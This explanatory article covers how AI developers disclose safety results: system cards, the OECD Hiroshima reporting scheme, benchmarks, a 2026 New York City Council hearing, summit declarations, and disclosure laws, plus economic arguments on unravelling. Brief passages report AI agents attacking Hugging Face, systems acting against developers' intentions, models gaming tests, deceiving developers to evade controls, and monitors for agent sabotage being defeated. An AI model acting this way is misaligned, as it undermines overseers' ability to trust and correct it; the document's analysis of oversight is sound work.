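# Public disclosure of AI safety results: transparency forums and open benchmarks

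## How developers disclose safety results in public

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behavior, usually before release, and most make some of the results public. They publish a report alongside a new model, fill in questionnaires that an international body posts online, take part in tests that several companies share, and occasionally answer questions from legislators. The most important companies here make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others include Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada.

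Public disclosure of safety results is fairly new. In 2018, researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short standard sheet of facts about a model. Long safety reports became the norm only after OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. The first broad legal duties to disclose took effect in 2025 and 2026.

People disagree about the value of publishing safety results. Supporters expect it to build trust and make companies compete on safety. Critics reply that results prove little when a company grades its own tests, that some results would help attackers, and that companies may suffer for being candid. Much of the disagreement is about procedural details, such as who ran a test and who decided which part of the result to publish.

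### The basic terms

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. The results can differ for the same model. For example, a model may be able to write working malware but almost never do so because its developer trained it to refuse, and a determined user may then find a phrasing that gets around the refusal.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which testers run on several models to compare their scores. Many safety evaluations are not benchmarks. In red-teaming, for example, a developer might hire ten biologists to spend a week trying to misuse a model, and nobody could repeat that exactly on a competitor's system.

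Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests, results, limits and safeguards. Some companies call this a "model card". A safety framework is a separate document in which a company publishes its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might commit to stronger protections for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Readers can then check the system card to see whether the newest model has reached that threshold.

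When reading these reports, it also matters whether a result was measured before or after the developer added safeguards. Suppose a developer writes 200 requests for help with breaking into computer networks and runs them on a version of its model that it has not yet trained to refuse anything. The model gives usable help with 120 of them. The pre-mitigation violation rate, which is the share of test prompts that get a response breaking the benchmark's safety rules, is 60%. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter that screens its answers, and runs the same 200 prompts again. This time six prompts get usable help, so the post-mitigation violation rate is 3%.

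The 3% and 60% figures are both correct, but they measure different risks. The 3% is roughly the rate for an ordinary customer who asks plainly. The 60% is closer to the rate for someone who stole the model and removed its safeguards, or for anyone using an open-weight model, which the public can download and alter. Neither figure covers customers who disguise their requests. Testers would need another run to measure that, with the prompts rewritten to get past the filter, and might find that 15% succeed. The 3% is also based on only six failures in 200, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to about 6%. A system card that gave only the 3% would be accurate but would omit most of what a worried reader wants to know.

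### Published reports

A system card describes a model at launch. Its safety figures go out of date as developers keep changing the model and attackers keep finding new methods. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, where it committed to keeping such figures up to date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the hub's four parts, which covered requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's safety training), hallucinations (factual errors), and the instruction hierarchy (whether a model follows the right order of priority when instructions from different sources conflict). The hub made it easier to follow OpenAI's models over time, but OpenAI still ran the tests and chose which ones to show.

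Each developer decides what to include in its system cards, so cards from different developers often list different tests under different headings. The main international attempt at a common format comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy states.

Its origin lies with the G7 governments, which in 2023, under Japan's presidency, started what they called the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. The code is voluntary, so the G7 wanted some way to see who was following it, and it gave the OECD the job of finding one. The result, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* recounts, opened on February 7, 2025. (This "framework" is a reporting scheme. It has nothing to do with a company's own safety framework in the sense above.)

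Any organization that develops, deploys or provides advanced AI systems may now submit a report, but reporting is voluntary. The OECD's list of filers for 2026 includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea.

Filers then answer questions about their practices. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* lists the subjects the first reports covered: risk identification and management, transparency, internal governance, content authentication, safety research, and efforts to advance "global interests". Most of the questions are about conduct, so a company could describe its testing program honestly and at length without giving a single test score. Readers who want to know how a particular model behaved still need a system card.

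Organizations fill in an online form, which they can save and return to, and may submit it at any time of year. The OECD publishes each response in full on its website, under the organization's name. It seems to publish them in batches, since every report listed for the second and third quarters of 2026 has the same publication date, October 2.

The OECD states that it does not review, screen, verify or redact the reports organizations send. Each organization is solely responsible for the accuracy of its report, must obtain its own internal approvals, and must leave out confidential, personal or otherwise sensitive information. Participants can gain recognition under a label called the HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand, but the OECD warns that the label is not an endorsement of an organization's practices or a certification that it complies with the code.

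Because the OECD will not redact submissions, a careful company has to remove sensitive material before it submits, and readers cannot see where anything was cut. Still, unlike scattered system cards, the scheme lets readers see which companies answered a common set of questions and check a year later whether the answers have changed.

In March 2026 the OECD announced that it was streamlining the questionnaire and invited organizations to try a pilot. The first version was for developers of advanced systems and drew 25 reports in its first round. Version 2.0, which followed the pilot, invites a wider range of organizations from across the AI industry and its customers. The OECD will use reports it received by September 1, 2026 in its next analytical review. The revision did not add any checking of the answers. The wider invitation will probably get more organizations into the habit of reporting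 but also make the reports harder to compare, because a school that uses a chatbot and a company that trains one have little in common to report.

### Shared benchmarks and outside scorecards

For a shared benchmark, an outside group rather than the developer decides which harms to cover, writes the prompts and sets the scoring rule. Either that group or the developers then run the models on the benchmark. A benchmark is open if its design and results are public, even if some test items stay secret.

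Some benchmark makers keep their prompts secret because a developer that has seen them can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then reflects memory more than safety. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes the hazard categories and grades of its AILuminate benchmark but withholds most of the prompts. The Center for AI Safety and its university partners released both the prompts and the code for HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, so anyone can rerun the test, but developers can also use the prompts to prepare their models for it. Both benchmarks rely mostly on AI models, trained or instructed for the task, to judge whether each answer breaks the rules.

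Outsiders can produce a scorecard without access to the models. They collect what the companies have published, sometimes send them a questionnaire, and grade every company on the same criteria. Stanford University researchers started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 with 100 yes-or-no indicators. They searched the public record for the first edition and asked developers to submit reports for the second. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades.

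A company earns points on the Stanford index for disclosure, so one that publishes an alarming test result can score higher than one that publishes nothing. The institute's panel also judges the substance of a company's safety work. A headline that company X "came first on safety" could be based on either assessment, so it is worth checking which.

### The live session: New York, October 5, 2026

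In all of these forms, the developer, or someone reading the developer's papers, has time to choose the words. Developers have less control over the wording in a live session. The New York City Council held one on October 5, 2026, while it was considering ten AI bills, according to the CBS News report *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. One bill would require third-party validation of some AI systems before anyone could deploy them in the city.

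Meta confirmed in late September that it would take part in the New York City Council's AI hearing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed after the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend even after the city issued a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

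Representatives of the four companies that did appear testified under oath, as Ya Libnan reported in *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads its team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Google sent Alice Friend, its director of AI and emerging technology policy, and Meta sent Shane Cahill, a policy director for legislation. All four joined by video link. Graham was the only one whose job is to test models. The Council also heard three former employees of the big developers, including Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September with a public warning that AI could escape human control.

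According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, Menin asked each of the four to promise not to release a model that had failed either an internal test or an evaluation by third parties the company had not selected.

Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. She cited the third parties involved in its evaluations and its work with the American and British governments, and said the company had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. This was a serious answer to a slightly different question. Under Menin's version, a failed test would have blocked a release even if OpenAI had not picked the testers, whereas Dwyer described the company looking at the evidence and deciding for itself.

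ABC Color reports that the other three companies mainly addressed a related question, how large the risk is. Graham said that Anthropic had spent four years working to quantify risks, including biological and cyber risks, and that the work was intricate. He added that Anthropic publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are, and he called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process. Cahill described a multilayered safety system and, when asked for a figure, said that he did not want to be imprecise. Friend said that Google uses specific frameworks to detect dangerous capabilities, but that the science is not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks. ABC Color reports no promise in Menin's terms from any of the four.

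A company has a fair reason to hesitate before promising to accept an evaluator it did not choose, though none of the witnesses seems to have mentioned it. The company might also have to accept a threshold it did not choose. A test of what a model can do has no natural pass mark. A result such as "The model solved 40% of the hacking tasks" counts as a failure only once somebody has set a threshold, and developers set their own in their safety frameworks. Supporters of outside testing would say that its purpose is to take such choices away from developers.

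Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", as KSAT reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer also conceded that voluntary commitments and self-regulation are not enough, and said OpenAI supports regulation of frontier models.

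A witness who lies under oath risks a perjury charge, and a company cannot easily skip a spoken question as it might skip one on a form. A hearing can therefore expose refusals and evasions that a written report would hide. But it is a poor way to learn test results. The council members could not check answers on the spot, and the accounts of the day contain much about policy and hardly any evaluation data.

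### From Bletchley to the Paris Declaration

Governments have used a series of international summits to get commitments from developers, and each summit has produced work that the next could build on.

- In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that called for more transparency from frontier developers. Several leading companies had published their safety policies beforehand, at the British government's request.
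- In May 2024, around the summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, to set thresholds in it beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies kept an exception for information that would raise risks, or would expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.
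- In February 2025 the summit moved to Paris, where those frameworks fell due. Sixty-one countries, China and India among them, signed a closing statement, and the United States and Britain refused, as Aktuálně.cz reported in *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Openness, transparency and safety were among the signatories' stated priorities, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*.
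- In February 2026 India hosted the summit in New Delhi. The OECD used the occasion for a session on how its Hiroshima reports could support national rules, with Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and Microsoft as co-hosts.
- On November 9, 2026, again in Paris, heads of government and company chiefs signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which the French presidency published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

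The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Government of the Netherlands, contains the most direct promise so far about test results. Its signatories agree to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a "publicly accessible shared repository", which "could" include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. If the signatories did this, they would provide findings about models in a common form, which the Hiroshima scheme lacks.

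The Declaration leaves its signatories wide discretion because it sets no date, names no body to run the repository, and does not settle who decides which findings are sensitive. In a separate passage, frontier developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They support independent evaluation only where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and in line with existing arrangements. The Declaration is not binding (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*), and the French group CeSIA says it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

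Published accounts of who signed disagree because the list changed within a day. On November 9, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil society organizations, and noted that the statement was still open to endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands published the most recent official list on November 10. It has nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Japanese developer Sakana AI and the civil society groups appear only on the Canadian list, and neither government explains why.

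The text also differs slightly between versions. The Canadian version refers to an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the French and Dutch versions add verification. Who did not sign may matter more than any of this. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, nor did Google or Meta, as BetaKit pointed out in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

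### What the law requires

The promises developers made at summits are voluntary, but legislators or regulators in three places have required disclosure. In each place, developers publish some documents and give others only to an official.

| Rules | Public | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use; incident reports |
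| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; transparency report with each new frontier model | Incident reports |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the safety framework and the model report, in some cases | Full safety framework; full model report; incident reports |

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required items. The state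 can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

Companies may cut material from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This improves on the Hiroshima procedure, where nobody outside the company can tell that anything was cut.

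Developers send two kinds of document to California's Office of Emergency Services and not to the public. Large developers submit summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers also report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days of discovery. The quarterly summaries may prove important because a company can run a powerful model internally for months before it publishes a system card, or can decide never to release the model.

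As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents to the state. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the legal publisher Mondaq. The bill text from the New York State Senate distinguishes incidents from test results. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, this is a critical safety incident unless it happens during an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior. A developer that catches a model scheming in such an evaluation therefore does not have to report it to the state on that ground, and outsiders will learn of it only from the published documents, if at all.

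The European Union relies more on the regulator. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Commission presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign. Signatories whose models fall under the stricter duties send their full safety framework and a detailed report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They also report serious incidents to the office, with deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. The public gets only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

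The three also differ on outside checks. Signatories of the European code must bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how far it used third parties, but does not require it to use any. New York's law does not require an outside audit either. In May 2026, state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to change that. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would provide for third parties to verify that developers comply with the transparency and safety requirements.

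## The view that disclosure builds trust and rewards safer developers

Supporters of disclosure expect published test results to improve safety indirectly, by changing how other people treat the developer and eventually how the developer behaves. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a summary of the first 19 Hiroshima reports, gives the official version of this view: organizations that voluntarily disclose their practices build public trust and help form a shared understanding of what responsible AI looks like.

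Trust alone would be a poor goal, because a company can win it with a well-written report on a badly tested model. This view also claims that disclosure makes trust depend on safety, so that careful developers gain something careless ones do not. This could happen in four ways: outsiders might check the claims, customers might choose the safer product, rivals might copy good practice, and lawmakers might learn what they can reasonably require.

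### The four routes

Outside checks work partly by deterrence. Suppose a company reports that its new model refuses 97% of requests for help with hacking, and publishes the prompts and the scoring rule. A university group then runs the same test on the released model and finds that it refuses only 81%, so the company has to explain the gap. A developer that expects such checks will take more care before it publishes results, even if hardly anyone reruns the tests.

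Customers can act on less detail, but they need to be able to compare products. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round of Hiroshima reports and suggested that business customers could use them to compare AI products, judge possible partners and settle what a contract should say about risk. A bank buying a chatbot for its account holders could pick the model that is hardest to trick into revealing customers' details, which would give the losing developer a reason to improve.

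Disclosure lets customers favor safer developers, but this incentive is much stronger for some risks than for others. A bank loses money if its chatbot leaks account details, but not if the same model helps a stranger on another continent design a pathogen, so it has little commercial reason to prefer a model that refuses to help the stranger. Competition for customers should therefore reward developers for protecting customers, and only incidentally for protecting everyone else. Governments are a partial exception, because they buy AI systems and are also responsible for public safety. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large business customers consider counting a meaningful Hiroshima AI Process report in a company's favor when they buy.

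The hope that rivals will copy one another's safety practices is called a "race to the top", a phrase closely associated with Anthropic. A developer that publicly adopts a safety practice puts pressure on other developers to follow, because their staff, their customers and journalists start to ask why they have not. Several developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic published one in 2023, though the order of events does not show that one caused the others.

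Awkward questions give a rival company a motive to adopt safer practices, but it also needs to know how. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous behavior in AI systems, points out that competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to exchange detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read other companies' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas, such as how to monitor a model for misbehavior, but she finds that these documents are seldom detailed enough to help much.

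Legislators who want to require a test have to know whether anyone can do it and roughly what it costs. If several companies already publish results from such a test, their lobbyists will struggle to argue that it is impossible. California's SB 53 followed a roughly similar pattern. By the time the state required large developers to publish safety frameworks, 16 companies had already promised in Seoul to do so.

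### Comparable scores or detailed evidence

Supporters disagree about what developers should publish. The official aim of the Hiroshima scheme was to "facilitate transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures", and comparability matters because people can't reward the safer developer without knowing which one it is. Bogen and colleagues explain that companies that report early can use a scheme to show they are responsible, but that the scheme becomes more valuable once outsiders can tell the best performers from those with a lot to improve. Companies may resist closer comparison for the same reason. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the Hiroshima reports.

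In *Race to the Top*, written when safety benchmarks were still rare, Isabella Duan argued that creating more of them should be a high priority. Machine-learning researchers already compete hard on benchmarks because a record score is easy to publish and easy for others to recognize, and Duan wanted to direct this competition toward safety. An AI company wants its systems to impress people and, to some degree, to be safe. As long as only capability has a well-known score, the two aims compete for the same staff and money. If ranking first on an honesty benchmark also impresses people, the company gives up less by working on safety.

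She also thought a technical contest could draw in researchers in China, because scores cross borders easily and people there might distrust a standard that Western companies had written. Auditors would also have something to measure. An auditor who only reviews a company's procedures relies heavily on judgment, and competition among auditors can push them toward leniency.

Duan did not expect enough good benchmarks to appear by default. A company has little reason to build a test that its own model will fail in public. Governments may have the motive but lack the technical skills, and academics usually get more credit for progress on established problems. She therefore called for competitions, prizes and independent institutions to host the work. At the time, the Center for AI Safety was offering up to $500,000 in prizes for benchmark ideas.

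Duan recognized that a benchmark can also mislead. Her example is an honesty test that catches only obvious lies. Developers who train for a high score on it may produce an honest model or one that hides its dishonesty well. She thought the risk worth taking because critics can find fault with a public test more easily than with a bad habit that the industry calls "best practice". Her argument is good for tests of visible behavior, such as whether a model gives bomb-making instructions. It is weaker for tests of whether a model would deceive its developer, because a critic who sees only a perfect score has little to criticize.

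Cotra, writing in September 2026, had a similar worry. After a wave of incidents in which AI systems had acted against their developers' intentions, many people in the industry were discussing how outsiders could verify companies' safety claims. She thought this discussion was premature because companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI were "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She also argued that no company's public claims covered all the important questions about that risk. Companies did report scores on tests of whether their models behaved as intended, but Cotra said it was hard to tell whether training had simply taught the models to game those tests.

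She would rather developers and outside investigators publish evidence than a verdict. For example, a company that uses a second AI model to watch its agents for sabotage might publish the verdict "our monitoring is adequate and the risk is low". The evidence might be that testers planted 300 acts of sabotage in the agents' records and the monitor caught 270, with a description of the 30 it missed. Given that evidence, a reader can disagree with the company about whether 90% is enough, and a rival can try the same test on its own monitor.

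Cotra also expects published evidence to bring in scientists from outside the industry, who know too little about what happens inside companies to contribute much to debates over safety standards. These scientists share the risk of a catastrophe but stand to gain less than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. Publication would also expose weak evaluators. If an evaluator releases only an overall judgment, outsiders can hardly tell whether its investigation was tough or lenient, so a company can get away with hiring a lenient evaluator.

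Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie. Cotra does not expect complete openness, because evaluators have limited staff and must respect companies' intellectual property. She gives the example of METR's report on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

Few people will read evidence in this much detail. A purchasing manager can use a table of scores but will probably not open the appendix. Duan's benchmarks would therefore be more useful to customers making a choice, and Cotra's evidence to outside checkers and rivals who want to copy.

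### Why a developer might publish a bad result

All four routes depend on developers publishing, including those with poor results, who would seem to do better by keeping quiet. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why silence might not help them, a result known as "unravelling".

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a merchant who sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The merchant knows how many apples are in each box, and buyers know that he knows. He cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a merchant with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The merchant therefore does best by telling the whole truth,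 even though Grossman gave him no competitors or repeat customers so that he would have every reason to mislead people.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

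Suppose, for example, that developers' safety scores run evenly from 0 to 100, that each developer knows its own score, and that customers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, customers expect the average and pay everyone 50. Developers above 50 would earn more by publishing, so they do. The silent developers now lie between 0 and 50, and customers who understand this pay them only 25. Those above 25 then publish too, and customers pay the rest 12.5. This continues until almost every developer has published except the one with the lowest score, which gains nothing either way.

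Now let publication cost each developer 10. A developer publishes only if its score minus 10 is more than customers pay for silence.

| Round | Silent if publishing is free | Price of silence | Silent if publishing costs 10 | Price of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Everyone | 50 | Everyone | 50 |
| 1 | Below 50 | 25 | Below 60 | 30 |
| 2 | Below 25 | 12.5 | Below 40 | 20 |
| 3 | Below 12.5 | 6.25 | Below 30 | 15 |
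| 4 | Below 6.25 | 3.1 | Below 25 | 12.5 |
| End | Almost nobody | 0 | Below 20 | 10 |

With a publishing cost of 10, the process stops at a score of 20. A developer that scores exactly 20 is left with 10 if it publishes. It gets the same if it stays silent, because customers pay the average score of the silent group, which runs from 0 to 20. Developers that score below 20 therefore stay silent. In this example, the cutoff is always twice the cost, until the cost reaches 50 and nobody publishes. The cost could be staff time, or the help that a detailed report gives to competitors. Even a modest cost keeps the least safe fifth of developers from publishing, and those are the developers the public most needs to hear about.

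### What the argument needs

The argument works only if people can verify the claims, at least after the sale. Grossman contrasts facts a doctor can prove, such as which medical school he attended, with the boast that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. The boast is hard to check, mainly because it is so vague. A developer's statement that its model is "safe" is hard to check for the same reason, which is roughly Cotra's complaint about the industry.

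Grossman proposed that when nobody can verify a good's quality, the seller can offer a warranty, a promise to pay if something visible goes wrong, such as a breakdown. Buyers then have reason to suspect that a seller who offers less than full cover expects breakdowns. Several AI developers already promise to protect business customers against some copyright claims. A promise to pay for a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence of a developer's confidence in its model, but no company could afford to keep it, so customers would have little reason to believe it.

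The audience must also notice silence and think worse of the developer for it. Suppose only half of the customers do, while the other half assume any silent developer is average and offer it 50. If the price is the average of what the two groups offer, developers whose products are worth less than about 33 stay silent, even though publishing is free. They get about 33 for products worth about 17 on average.

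Finally, people must be certain that the developer has run the test. The merchant knows how many apples he packed, but a developer may never have checked whether its model can help with a cyberattack. Suppose that half of the developers have run a test, that customers cannot tell which half, and that the untested models are as good on average as the rest. Customers who reason correctly will then pay about 41 for a model with no published result, and a developer that ran the test and scored below 41 can hide among those that never ran it. Even if nine in ten have run it, a developer that scores below about 24 can still hide.

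A duty to publish results could backfire without a duty to test, because a developer that feared a bad result could avoid publishing it by not running the test.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people treat silence as bad news. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it. Another player, the receiver, then acted on what the sender had or had not said. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Withholding would have gained them nothing if receivers had reasoned like Grossman's apple buyers, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information.

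The experimenters also asked the players what they believed. Senders were right on average about how receivers would act, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs. They seem to have withheld information because they correctly expected to benefit from doing so. An AI company with a communications department can presumably also predict how its readers will react.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of skepticism among receivers who did not get repeated feedback, so people might learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly found out what had been withheld. Readers of safety disclosures have few chances to learn this way, because they may never see a result that a developer leaves out, or may see it only after an accident. Journalists and professional buyers who follow the industry for years could well judge silence better than laboratory participants, but experiments of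 this kind can't settle that.

### How far the conditions hold for AI developers

Anyone with access to a released model can check a benchmark result by rerunning the test, if its prompts and scoring rule are public. Outsiders can test a model without its safeguards, or one used only inside the company, only if the company gives them access or releases the model's weights. Some companies do give outsiders access. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehavior and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, METR also published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. These checks are valuable, but they cover a small part of what the companies claim.

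In Grossman's model, the seller cannot lie, and California's penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk partly impose the same constraint on AI developers. But many statements are vague, and a prosecutor would find it hard to show that a vague statement is false. Bogen and colleagues found that in the 24 Hiroshima reports filed by late November 2025, organizations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

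Few people look for missing disclosures. Those who compile outside scorecards do, which helps, but even specialists may not know what to look for. Bogen and colleagues received 110 responses to a survey of the AI community, and about half of the respondents knew of the Hiroshima scheme but not in detail. Of the 17 organizations on the task force that helped develop the scheme, fewer than half filed a report. If the unravelling argument held here, readers would have thought worse of those that didn't file, and more of them would probably have filed. The review recommends stronger incentives to take part, which suggests that not filing did them little harm.

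Readers can learn something from a developer's silence only if they know it has a result to hide, and recent laws do the most to meet this condition. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk summary when they release a frontier model, so readers know that something is wrong if the summary is missing. A missing result from a single test is harder to interpret. If a developer reports on biological weapons and hacking but not on whether its model would sabotage the people who oversee it, readers cannot tell whether it has a bad result or no result. An outside group can avoid this problem by running the same benchmark on every major model and publishing all the scores, because the developer then has no result to withhold. This is a good argument for Duan's proposal, though it applies only to what a benchmark can measure and to models that the group can use.

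The harm that publishing can do varies greatly by subject. Publishing a model's rate of factual errors does the developer little harm beyond embarrassment, whereas a full account of a successful attack on the model's safeguards could help the next attacker. When a developer leaves something out, readers cannot easily tell whether it was protecting the public or itself. California's rule that companies must explain their redactions reduces this doubt a little, although the companies write the explanations themselves.

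## The view that self-reported results reassure without proving safety

Critics of self-reporting object to the results developers publish as well as the ones they leave out. A developer chooses the tests for its own model, runs them, decides what counts as a pass, and decides what to publish. It can make each choice in good faith and still produce a report that makes the model look safer than it is. The critics conclude that a favorable report is weak evidence that a model is safe, even when every number in it is correct.

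A developer that wants to show that its new model will not help anyone make a chemical weapon could ask it chemistry exam questions, or send it the kind of request a real attacker would send. It could give its testers an afternoon or a month to find a phrasing that works. It could call the result acceptable if the model helps with fewer than one request in five, or fewer than one in a hundred. It could then publish the whole record or a single reassuring sentence, and someone who reads only the sentence can't tell how hard the test was.

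A good report is less reassuring if unsafe models often get good reports too. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and that 90% of safe models get good reports. If strict outside testers would give good reports to only 20% of unsafe models, a good report from them raises the chance that this model is safe from 50% to 82%. If developers who run their own tests would give good reports to 70% of unsafe models, a good report from them raises the chance only to 56%. Nobody knows the real percentages, and critics argue that readers cannot estimate them.

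The same reasoning makes bad news more believable than good news, because a developer has little reason to make its own model look worse than it is. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI executive, Tom Duff Gordon, told British MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered this as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, and it is better evidence than a high score, since OpenAI gave up a product launch. But outsiders learn little from it about the models OpenAI did release, which passed tests and thresholds the company chose itself.

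### Who checks the claims

Duff Gordon was speaking to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which also questioned Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, said of its released models that "we think they are safe and we have mitigations in place". He added that the company was still learning how people use them.

The committee's November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*, named the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims as one of ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards. Developers had assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. However, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the evidence showed that each company applies its own safety thresholds and judges for itself whether its systems meet them.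 Outside evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, and even the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced systems, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

The committee's proposals would take some choices away from developers. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, using technical evidence from AISI. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent verification of safety claims and could delay or prohibit a release. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their claims and give evaluators meaningful access, and a material change to a system would trigger a new assessment. None of this is law yet, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has taken up part of the idea. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he told MPs in November that he would use Britain's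 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks.

CeSIA, the French group that criticized the Paris Declaration as too weak, also wants testing that companies do not control, which the Declaration may not deliver. The general part of the text published by the Government of the Netherlands commits signatories to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" under the oversight of national authorities. The paragraph on developers' own commitments is weaker because it ties outside evaluation to existing arrangements, under which a developer usually picks its evaluators and agrees the terms with them. A developer could therefore keep this promise without changing anything. The Declaration also contains no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc pointed out, so each developer sets its own.

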